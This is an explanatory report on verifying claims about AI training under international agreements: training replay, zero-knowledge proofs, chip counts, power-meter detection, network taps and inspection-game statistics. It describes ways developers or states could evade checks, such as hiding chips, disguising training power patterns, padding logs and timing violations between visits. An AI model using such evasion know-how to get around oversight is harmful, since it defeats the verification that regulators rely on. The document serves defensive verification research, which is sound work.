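Replay also exposes secrets, since the verifier needs the weights, data and settings for every segment it repeats. Su and colleagues assume that the checkers have access to the data, and offer no privacy if there is a dispute. This may be acceptable between a company and its cloud provider, but hardly between OpenAI and a foreign government. The two sides could do the replay in a data centre they both trust not to leak, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this a tall order. *A system overview for near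 term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would replay samples from the committed records on computers with no outside connection.

### Why a replay is inexact

Even when a developer's records are accurate, replaying the training usually produces slightly different weights, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A training chip does many calculations in parallel and may add the results in a different order each time. Different chip models also divide up the work differently. The small discrepancies carry over into later training steps.

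The verifier therefore needs a tolerance, which has to be wide enough for honest noise and too narrow for cheating. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define it relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = distance between the replayed and the claimed checkpoint ÷ distance the weights moved in the segment

A training segment counts as reproducible if replaying it gives an error below a limit, ε. Hardware noise may push the error above ε, but only with a small probability, δ. The error is the distance between the replay's final weights and the claimed checkpoint, divided by how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the replay ended 0.1 units from the checkpoint, the error is 1%. Dividing by the movement matters because the same gap would be very suspicious if the weights had moved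 only 0.2 units.

Su and colleagues set their tolerance by repeating the same honest training on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and recording how much the gradients differed. A gradient is the list of changes that the training software calculates for the parameters. They compared gradients because later steps in the software can shrink a suspicious difference before it reaches the weights. They looked at the whole spread of differences because an average could hide a large change to a few parameters. In the attack tests, they multiplied the largest differences from honest training by three as a safety margin.

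When the tolerance came from the same kind of training, the verifier wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps, even without the safety margin. The highest rate was 1.1%, when Su and colleagues set the tolerance on one dataset and used it on another, with the margin included. At that rate, a verifier who checked 100 honest segments would expect about one false alarm, so a single failed replay justifies repeating the test on other chips but is a poor basis for an accusation.

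Another option is to make the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that a replay matches to the last digit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips. The slowdown can be much greater in large clusters. When developers split individual layers of a model across chips, the available fixed-order settings reduce the speed of communication between the chips by 64% to 89%. For reasons like this, Su and colleagues think exact replay is hard to use in highly optimised training. Still, exact replay would remove the argument over what counts as noise, and a slowdown of a few per cent may be acceptable where the parties distrust each other.

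### Replay schemes since 2021

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced replay for verifying training in 2021, under the name *proof-of-learning*. The developer records which data went into each update and saves intermediate weights, and the verifier repeats selected updates. If the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones, that is evidence that someone did the training. It is weaker evidence that the developer followed the declared procedure throughout, because the original check summarized the difference in weights for each segment as a single distance and allowed a fairly generous margin. Researchers have since forged proofs that pass some of the published checks.

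*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea for governments. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of every training run. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that each snapshot matches a transcript. Chip-producing countries track chips so that nobody can build up a hidden stock. The scheme would prove more than proof-of-learning does, because a snapshot without a matching transcript would point to an undeclared run. However, the paper only proposes a design, and does not test it on a model or measure its cost. Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Anyone could train a model on these chips without the scheme detecting it, if the run was small enough to fit on them.

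Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose *proof-of-training-data*, a method meant to show that a given dataset and procedure produced a given model. Their most reliable test is retraining, but it takes too much compute to use on more than a few segments of the training run, so they add less demanding tests that a verifier can run on every segment. One works because a model briefly does unusually well on text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint does no better on the batch that supposedly came just before it than on other data, the training transcript is probably false.

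This is a good way to catch a developer that lists data it never used, but it is much less effective against the missing dataset from the first section. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) explains that a model can show all the expected traces of the declared data and still have trained on other data. In the paper's tests, the earlier method had low detection rates for added data.

Liu and Sharma's own method records every update as it happens. A program running alongside the training software stores a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, and a hash of the data. Each record depends on the one before it, so nobody can remove a record later without breaking the chain. During training, the program also replays about 1% of updates, chosen at random, on the developer's machines. An outsider can later check that a particular text was in the training data, but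 checking that a text was absent requires the developer to open the data and model to the verifier.

Liu and Sharma tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The system almost always detected added, removed and substituted data when there was enough of it to poison a model effectively. In principle, it could answer the yes-or-no question of the novelist from the previous section. But the recording program runs on computers that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the developer cannot imitate or modify it, which they call an engineering assumption. This seems reasonable for what they built, a public leaderboard of research models, but less reasonable against a state with a large budget for breaking software.

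Su and colleagues studied a narrower task, fine-tuning existing models rather than training new ones from scratch. Their largest language model had 4 billion parameters. Verification added 14.3% to the computation, and no attack they tried succeeded. Verification still caught the attacks when the developer kept checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, which cut storage almost 2,000-fold. They don't claim to detect deviations too small to show up in the gradients, or attacks on the extra data the software uses to resume training.

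### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer convince a verifier that a claim is true without handing over any of these files. The developer's computer produces a proof, a small piece of data showing that a calculation gave the claimed result. The verifier runs software that accepts or rejects the proof, and learns nothing about the secret inputs beyond the truth of the claim. If the mathematics is sound, it is practically impossible to make an acceptable proof for a false claim.

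Proofs of training have traditionally aimed to show that a certain model results from a certain dataset and random seed. According to Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, existing methods prove this by following the entire training process. This takes an enormous amount of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model because it is long, often random, and every step depends on the state left by earlier steps.

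The first practical version, by Sanjam Garg and colleagues in 2023, worked only for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. According to figures collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model with about 1,000 parameters took ten minutes to prove, after an hour of preparation. A 2024 system called Kaizen handled an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters but needed about 15 minutes for each training update. At that rate, proving a million updates one after another would take 28 years. Baker and colleagues estimated that such a proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

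Fine-tuning is easier to prove when the developer trains only a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. VeriLoRA, a 2026 system, proves one such update for a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. That is a large advance, but a full training run consists of very many updates to all the parameters.

Other systems prove a property of the training or the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that the developer limited the influence of each training example and added the promised amount of random noise, a standard technique for protecting personal data. Liang and colleagues put the time for one such proof at about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters. In ZKAudit (2024), the developer first proves that a committed dataset produced a committed model. Auditors can then request calculations on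 either, such as a check for whether the dataset contains a certain work. The largest model that Liang and colleagues list for ZKAudit has 3.5 million parameters.

Liang and colleagues' method needs much less computation because it doesn't cover the training process. The developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses a set of test texts, then proves what score that checkpoint gets on them. Producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check it in less than half a second. These times come from timing parts of the calculation separately on artificial data and adding the results, so a complete system might be slower. The proof doesn't show whether the developer trained the model on the declared data, trained it on something else or copied the weights from a competitor.

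Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that even a full frontier training run could become provable. Earlier systems convert the model's numbers into a form that suits the mathematics of the proof, so they verify a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The new design would check the actual calculation, but only at randomly selected points. When an auditor challenges a training step, the developer reruns it on ordinary chips and proves that selected values match the hashes it published during training. The team estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, mostly to make the chips add numbers in a fixed order.

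Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype would take about three years, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving, at a useful scale, the part of training that calculates changes to the weights. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design also excludes reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models and training runs spread across several data centres, so it would not yet cover much of how developers now make their best models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's more cautious design keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option for when they mature.

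| Method | What it can establish | Largest language model tested, in parameters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment replay, Su and colleagues | Selected segments of fine-tuning followed the declared procedure | 4 billion | 14.3% more computation |
| Recorded updates, Liu and Sharma | Which data went into the recorded run | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning update was correct | 13 billion, of which only a small add-on changes | About 250 seconds per update |
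| Checkpoint score, Liang and colleagues | A committed model gets a certain score | 13 billion, adding up separate measurements | 131 seconds per test |
| Sampled proof of a full run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | The run followed a committed plan and stayed under a FLOP limit | None | 2% to 10% of training cost, estimated |

The example model is 15 times larger than the largest model in this table. The methods that cover training from start to finish have been tested at the smallest scale or not at all, so developers could not simply adopt them for a frontier run today.

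### Which claims records can settle

Of the four kinds of claim, records are most useful for *computation*. The verifier can find large errors with arithmetic. A committed transcript contains the model size, the number of updates and the amount of data in each update, so the verifier can calculate the FLOP of the declared run and replay samples to confirm it. This also works for reinforcement learning if the transcript includes the attempts the developer discarded.

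Records can also show that declared data went into a run. An unbroken chain of checkpoints from random starting weights to the released model gives some assurance that no other data did, because the transcript has to account for every update. The verifier could still miss a small dataset if the developer used it in only a few segments and the verifier replayed only other segments. Also, if the developer trained another model on the undeclared dataset and used that model to write training text, the transcript would correctly list the text but contain no trace of its origin.

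For *test results*, the verifier can repeat the test on the committed checkpoint or ask for a proof of the score. If the developer submitted a hash of its test log before release, the verifier also knows that the log existed by then. These checks establish whether the model scored 12%, and probably whether the developer knew, but not how often the developer ran the test.

Claims about conduct are the hardest to check, because much of the evidence is not in the training transcript. For example, a two-week gap in a series of dated commitments is consistent with a declared pause, but the developer could have continued the run on another cluster.

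Hashes cannot show that a developer's records are complete. They prevent the developer from changing what it recorded, but an unrecorded run has no hash, and the verifier has no segment of it to select. The 20,000 chips in the example provide about 175 million chip-hours a year. The declared run used 16.7 million, which leaves enough for nine more runs of the same size. Under the chip accounting that Baker and colleagues propose, the developer would also declare the rest of the work and let the verifier replay samples of it. But this accounting depends on the verifier knowing how many chips the developer has. A developer that owned 40,000 could declare only 20,000 and produce complete and accurate records for those.

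*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* suggests a way to rule out frontier training without the verifier knowing what a data centre is doing. Answering customers' questions can be split into separate jobs, while the parts of a large training run depend on one another, so a data centre could show that it was not training a frontier model by proving that its work was separable. This could reduce the work that developers have to declare, but the verifier would still have to know that the data centre exists.

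Even the records of declared work need some outside evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer who produces all the commitments could invent a consistent set for computation that never took place. Their design therefore includes a device that records the traffic between the developer's machines during training. Preferably, the auditor owns the device and installs it, which requires entering the data centre.

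## What can inspectors establish at a data centre?

A verifier who visits a data centre can check facts that are assumed in a developer's records, such as how many chips the site has and what they are connected to. So far, such inspections are mainly proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that visits are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Most proposals therefore have inspectors leave equipment behind.

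### Four designs

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. In principle each could work alone, so a cheat would have to get past all of them:

- *On-chip security features* make AI chips log traces of their own activity. They offer the fullest view, but rivals may distrust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing.
- *Network taps* copy the data passing between chips so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work.
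- *Analog sensors* measure physical quantities such as power, which the verifier compares with what the declared work should have used.
- *Whistleblower programmes* encourage staff to report violations.
- *Interviews* may expose inconsistencies between what different employees know.
- *National intelligence activities* include spying on people, computers and communications.

The verification layers that rely on people need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chips, taps and sensors until researchers solve many problems.

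*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that rival states build and guard a neutral data centre together. Each developer's machines would produce hashes of their data and code. The developer would later send the encrypted data to the neutral site, which would check it against the rules and release only the result.

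*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, argues that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. For example, if chips' locations cannot yet be verified remotely, inspectors can count the chips on site.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Cankaya wants equipment that developers can add to existing data centres, and he does not want confidential data to leave the building, even in encrypted form. The verifier would receive hashes, and any recomputation would happen in a sealed room on the developer's site.

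### The building and its chips

Suppose the developer from the hypothetical declaration admits inspectors to the site where it keeps its 20,000 chips. They start by walking through the building with its floor plans, electrical drawings and network diagrams, looking for rooms, power feeds and cables missing from those documents. If the power supply and cooling could support 56 megawatts and the declared chips need 28, the developer should explain the difference, although it may have built ahead of demand. Unlisted cables matter more, because a network tap is of little use if traffic can bypass it.

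This step needs no new technology and no downtime, but it shows inspectors the building's layout, suppliers and cooling design, which competitors would like to see.

Next the inspectors count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a registry that records each chip's owner and location. If each server holds eight chips, 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 servers. At two minutes per server, one team would need about 83 hours to check them all, so inspectors would normally check a random sample. Reading labels does not interrupt computing, but opening a server does, and removing one during a training run could force the whole run to restart from its last checkpoint.

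Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be ready in less than a year. Each chip could instead prove its location remotely by answering signals from servers in known places, since a distant chip takes longer to reply, but they estimate that this is at least two years away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

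The count shows that 20,000 chips are present. If the manufacturer's sales records show 25,000 delivered to the company, the inspectors know to ask about the other 5,000.

### Chips that nobody declared

A cheat could evade inspectors by doing the forbidden work at another site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a design for monitoring a data centre's network traffic, explicitly excludes undeclared compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a cheat could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then apply the results in a large training run on the monitored one.

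In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for 50 clusters like the one in the example, though the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners.

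Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In the analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below. They conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is actively hiding them.

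At the speed assumed in the previous section, 10,000 hidden chips could repeat the example's training run in about 70 days, while 1,000 would need almost two years. One draft treaty in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, a threshold far below the size satellites can find.

The usual answer, as in Shavit's scheme, is to track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips, and prefer tracking to searching for secret data centres. That seems right for new chips, but it misses the millions already sold, which will matter until they wear out or fall behind newer models. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs to cheat, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

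The objection is strongest between rival states. A company that hid 10,000 chips from its own regulator would also have to hide them from its accountants, its electricity supplier and everyone who worked at the site, whereas a state can order them all to keep quiet.

### Seals, cameras and cables

The developer could move chips in or out after the inspectors leave. To guard against this, inspectors can put tamper-evident seals on servers and unused network ports, film the racks, and monitor every door large enough for equipment. Scher and Thiergart note that data centres already have fences and cameras, so the new element is letting foreign inspectors use them or install their own.

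Seals and cameras can show that nobody has added, removed or rewired a chip, but they show nothing about the software. Most secrets stay protected if the cameras film only racks and the recordings stay in the building. The main burden is maintenance, because chips in a cluster of 20,000 fail regularly and every repair may break a seal. Someone then has to record the reason and fit a new seal. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a highly capable state in the foreseeable future, so he would also keep guards or sensors at the site.

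Inspectors can also use cameras to enforce a limit on what the chips can do together. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The connections between pods would be fast enough to carry answers to customers but too slow for ordinary large-scale training, in which chips constantly exchange gradients.

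A pod that serves 10,000 customers at once and sends each of them 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, needs to transmit 2 megabytes a second. The gradients for the 200-billion-parameter example model take up 400 gigabytes, so sending one set over a connection of that speed would take more than two days. A training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

This would use existing networking equipment, and inspectors would never see code. However, it would also restrict legitimate work such as generating video, and new training methods that exchange less data could make it less effective. The developer would have to stop the cluster while engineers changed the cables.

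### Measuring power

To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors can start with a power meter on the supply cable. The developer does not control the meter, and inspectors can fit it without access to the chips.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, recognise training by the rhythm of its power use. In each training step, the chips calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second across the whole cluster. Power use has no such steady rhythm when the chips are answering customers' requests, because the requests arrive and finish at different times.

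The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency loses track of it. Kimpson and colleagues instead use a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations and raised false alarms in 1% of observations where there was no large training run. The method needs only two meter readings a second.

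They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The most successful, varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree, hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. But over a whole day, the detection method still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, disguising the training this way also took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

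These figures come from simulated power readings, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. The method also assumes that the chips work in step, and other equipment with a similar cycle could cause a false alarm.

A meter is much worse at measuring *how much* computation took place. The energy needed for one operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) measured these effects on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format.

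If the verifier can also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the limit falls to 5.9% in the best case. For the example's 20,000 chips, 5.9% of a year's full-speed capacity is still about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, more than the entire declared training run. This is an upper limit, and a developer that cheats might not be able to reach it.

### Recording the traffic

Inspectors can get more specific evidence from network taps, which they fit to the cables that connect a group of chips with the outside world. In Cankaya's design, an optical splitter copies the light in the cable. The splitter is made of fused glass fibres, so both sides can check it under a microscope. A simple device then computes hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic, or a way of reproducing it, and must supply the original data for any hash that the verifier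 later selects.

This suits a cluster that answers customers, since every question and answer has to cross the tapped cable. Training is harder to follow because most of its traffic stays inside the cluster. The taps must either surround the whole cluster or record its internal connections, which carry far more data. Inspectors who also have a power meter may still detect hidden training. If a cluster uses full power for a week while almost no data goes in or out, they have reason to ask for an explanation.

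Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and takes weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet shown that the design can meet these targets. The developer would have to store the recorded traffic or make it exactly reproducible, and briefly disconnect cables to fit the taps.

### Recomputing samples

Trusted machines repeat random samples of the recorded work, as they would with a training transcript, to check that it matches what the chips did.

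The difficulty is finding machines that both sides trust. Cankaya thinks rival states will not manage to build a complex chip that neither suspects, so his sealed room would contain at least three small computer systems with different hardware and software. The developer, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one. All the systems receive the same data and repeat the same work, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs match.

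Each system can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculations. A simpler, more secure computer sends these chips the inputs but not the answer the developer claimed, so a compromised chip can't copy that answer and has to do the calculation.

The main cluster can keep working during these checks. The developer pays for the extra machines and their guards, and must bring secret data into a room containing its rival's equipment. Cankaya thinks the room might need only about three server racks, so guarding it would be far easier than guarding a whole data centre to the same standard.

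### Could inspectors steal the model?

Developers will object that this equipment gives outsiders new ways to steal weights and trade secrets. The example model's weights would fit on a drive small enough for an inspector's pocket. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a state-run AI project's code could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

Cankaya proposes letting the developer monitor everything a tap sends out. The developer receives a copy of each hash and computes the same hash itself. If the two differ, the tap may be sending something other than the correct hash. A device controlled by the developer also converts each light signal into electricity and back, and changes its timing, so that neither the shape nor the timing of the signal can carry a hidden message.

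For the taps, this is a fairly convincing answer, because a tap has one simple job that the developer can repeat. The sealed room is more difficult because its machines handle the weights themselves and run complicated programs supplied by the verifier. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from the room could matter. For example, the verifier could rig one of its machines to give a wrong answer, which would block the result and leak one bit to the verifier. Stealing 400 gigabytes this way would take about three trillion errors, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only 256. The two sides would need to agree on how many errors to allow before they investigate.

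The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose carries a different risk, because the developer has to send its secrets off-site. However, the states can concentrate their guards and experts in one place. Cankaya's design keeps the data on site but needs a very secure room at every large data centre, and he leaves open whether a few shared rooms would be safer.

Inspectors can also steal secrets without using the equipment. Cankaya suggests teams of inspectors with different backgrounds who watch each other. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspecting a data centre does not expose a military site. These precautions would probably satisfy a developer dealing with its own regulator, which can punish leaks. It may be safer for rival states to start with meters and chip counts, which don't require access to the weights.

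### The return visit

When the inspectors return, they compare the seals with their photographs and look up every repair that broke a seal. They count another random sample of chips, walk the cable routes again, and check that the cameras ran without gaps. They may also replace some of the splitters and sensors and take the old ones to a laboratory. To limit disruption, Cankaya wants parts that staff can replace while the system is running.

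If the inspectors suspect a hidden model, they can fill a server's memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it. The server can answer quickly and correctly only if it holds the data, which leaves no room for anything else. The test takes a pod out of service for tens of minutes, or for hours if the inspectors also fill its storage drives. It only shows what was in memory during the test, so a developer with enough warning could move the model elsewhere first.

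### Checking a declared pause

*Managed access* means agreeing on what inspectors need to establish and hiding everything else from them. Suppose the developer announces another two-week pause. It wants to keep serving customers on the same 20,000 chips without revealing who the customers are, how many it has or which models they use.

The simplest check would be to switch the cluster off. A meter reading close to zero would need hardly any interpretation, but the developer would lose 6.7 million chip-hours, worth more than $13 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A managed-access inspection could avoid most of that cost:

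1. Before the pause, the inspectors check every power cable to the cluster and fit their meters. They also look for batteries between the meters and the chips, because these could smooth out the rhythm of training.
2. The developer saves a checkpoint of the model it is training and gives the inspectors its hash.
3. During the pause, the meters send their readings to a sealed computer on the site. The full readings would show how busy the service was each hour, so the computer releases only one answer a day: whether it found a pattern that looks like training.
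4. If it did, the developer has to explain the period in question. It could let the machines in the sealed room repeat some of the work from that time, and again release only the result.
5. After the pause, the developer resumes training from the saved checkpoint. The verifier replays the first stretch to confirm that the new weights follow from the old ones.

Unlike the meter, the last step can reveal that the developer secretly continued training the model at another site, because using the improved weights would leave a visible break in the model's history. The developer could still use those weights in a different model with no declared connection to this one.

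A developer that disguised its training as well as Kimpson and colleagues did would also gain less from cheating. If their small experiments are a good guide, two weeks of disguised training would achieve about as much as four to seven days of normal training.

But a small training run might go unnoticed among everything else on the meter, and Kimpson and colleagues allow for some minor training in the background even when the main work is answering customers. Dividing the cluster into pods would limit such training. One pod of 128 chips could perform about 6 × 10^22 operations in two weeks, or 0.25% of the example's training run.

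In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at tasks and is then trained on them. Generating the attempts looks like answering customers, both on the power meter and on the slow connections between pods. The developer could generate attempts during the pause and train on them afterwards. The two sides would have to agree in advance whether the pause forbids this. If it does, the inspectors would need to check samples of the recorded traffic to see whether the questions came from customers.

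### What has been built

The individual parts of these designs are at very different stages.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | Ordinary equipment and methods | Agreements that admit inspectors, and a full registry of chips |
| Power and current sensors | Laboratory measurements on A100 and H200 chips | Tests at a working data centre |
| Network taps | Commercial products for recording traffic | A version that rival states could both trust |
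| Pods with slow connections | Suitable networking equipment | A trial against a developer trying to cheat |
| Filling memory | Early experiments | A reliable test for large clusters |
| Sealed room for recomputation | Software that exactly reproduces the work of a small model | The room and its combination of trusted machines |
| Neutral data centre | A design | A site, and states willing to build it |

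The H200 measurements come from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which used equipment from the engineering company Amodo Design. They include cases where short periods of training were hidden among declared customer work. Amodo has also run the early memory experiments. Network taps have the longest commercial record. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to record and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt. But Deutsche Börse didn't have to design its taps to resist a foreign government.

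Harack and colleagues estimate that devices outside the AI chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, while new security features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. They judge that inspectors could not verify rules on data-centre computation with 2025 equipment, but could after about five years of serious effort. These estimates assume that governments want the system and pay for it. Five years may be optimistic, since the hardest parts have no working prototype.

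Scher and Thiergart's argument about physical access therefore matters most in the near term. Physical access works well for counting chips and checking cables, but inspectors can't tell what a server is computing by standing next to it. Until the sealed rooms exist, they would have to read the job schedules and code themselves to find out, which a rival government would probably refuse to allow.

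## How many inspections are enough?

Inspectors who are allowed to read a developer's job schedules and code won't have time to read everything, so they have to check a sample. They can use statistics to work out how large a random sample should be. But a developer that wants to cheat will think about what the inspectors are likely to check, so the inspectors also have to consider the developer's incentives and their own.

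### Random samples

Suppose a fraction f of the items in a declaration is false, and inspectors check n items at random. Each check misses the false items with probability 1 − f, so:

chance of finding at least one false item = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the items are false, inspectors need 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false one. If 0.1% are false, they need 2,995. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the collection, provided it is much larger than the sample. If a check recognises a false item only half the time, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299 when 1% of the items are false.

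In a small collection, somewhat fewer checks are enough. The example training run from earlier had 833 segments, and a verifier with 1,000 chips needed 20 hours to replay each one. If the developer falsified a third of the segments, replaying eight would give the verifier about a 96% chance of detecting it. If the developer falsified only eight, the verifier would have to replay about 260 for a 95% chance, which would take seven months.

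Inspectors have to check the most when even a single violation matters. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes a store of spent nuclear fuel with 100 sealed casks. One fuel element contains about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out a bomb, so inspectors need to detect even one broken seal. To have a 95% chance of finding it, they must check 95 of the 100 seals.

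Avenhaus and Krieger also consider how quickly inspectors would discover a theft. Inspectors check the whole store once a year and can make up to three visits in between, while a dishonest operator times the theft to delay discovery. To keep the expected delay to six months, inspectors could check 84 seals on one visit, 50 on each of two visits, or 46 on each of three. One visit needs the fewest checks in total, but at five minutes per seal it takes seven hours, which may be too much for one day.

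### Predictable checks

If the developer knows which 299 items the inspectors will draw, it can make those items true and falsify others. The chance of detection is then zero, whatever the formula gives. This is why the developer in the replay procedure described earlier commits to its checkpoints before a public source of randomness selects the segments.

The developer can also change the collection being sampled. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), one of the first mathematical treatments of the subject, includes this problem. For example, a developer could pad its job log with trivial, honest jobs until false entries made up 0.1% of the log instead of 1%. The chance that 299 checks would find a false entry would then fall from 95% to 26%. Inspectors could counter this by making jobs that used more chip-hours more likely to be selected.

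Routine also makes checks predictable. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises 80% of the faults in them. The chance of finding a particular faulty control is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. These figures assume the auditor picks the 8 controls at random each year. If the auditor reuses the same checklist every year, the company can neglect the other 12 without being caught.

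The same applies to dates. In Dresher's game, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. Suppose there is one visit a year, and a developer loses as much by getting caught as it gains by cheating successfully. The inspector's best plan gives each month from January to November a 1 in 13 chance of the visit and December a 2 in 13 chance. December gets more because the developer can wait for the visit and cheat afterwards. Even so, a developer that waits will be able to cheat undetected 11 times out of 13.

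One visit a year is therefore a very weak check if everyone knows there won't be a second. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency and use a public random draw to decide when inspections happen. If each month's draw is independent, a visit in March does not reduce a cheat's risk of being inspected in April.

### False alarms

Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks, one of which involves a real violation, and the test raises a false alarm in 1% of checks where there is no violation. The 999 checks without a violation produce about ten false alarms. Even if the test never misses a violation, only about one alarm in 11 is real.

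Inspectors who investigate all 11 alarms will find an innocent explanation for ten of them, often after days of work and complaints from the developer. They learn to expect a faulty sensor or a rounding error. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right ten times out of 11 and might never find out about the one real violation. A developer that understands this can keep its violations small enough to resemble the usual errors.

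Frequent automatic tests make the problem worse. The power-meter test by Kimpson and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute observation. A day has 288 such observations, so a cluster that did no training would set off about three false alarms a day if inspectors treated each observation separately.

A second test can greatly reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it also has a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 0.1 of the ten false alarms will remain on average. But if the same faulty chip causes errors in both tests, the second test doesn't help.

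Inspectors can also raise the threshold for an alarm, but they then miss more violations. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, studied this choice for seismic instruments that estimate the size of underground nuclear tests. In the model, the inspecting state does best by setting the highest threshold that still deters the other side. This is risky, because the other side would start to violate the treaty if the threshold were slightly higher. Weissenberger therefore considers some extra caution natural.

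### When cheating pays

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat it as an extension of ordinary statistical testing in which the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide illegal actions. The simplest version needs four numbers:

- g is what the developer gains from cheating if nobody detects it.
- L is what it loses if inspectors catch it.
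- p is the probability of an inspection.
- d is the probability that an inspection detects the cheating.

Inspectors catch a cheat with probability p × d. Its expected result is therefore (1 − pd) × g − pd × L, while an honest developer gets zero. Cheating does not pay when:

p × d ≥ g / (g + L)

The table shows the inspection rate this requires when L is 9.

| Gain from cheating, g | Required rate if d = 0.5 | Required rate if d = 0.8 |
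|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 31% |
| 6 | 80% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 62.5% |
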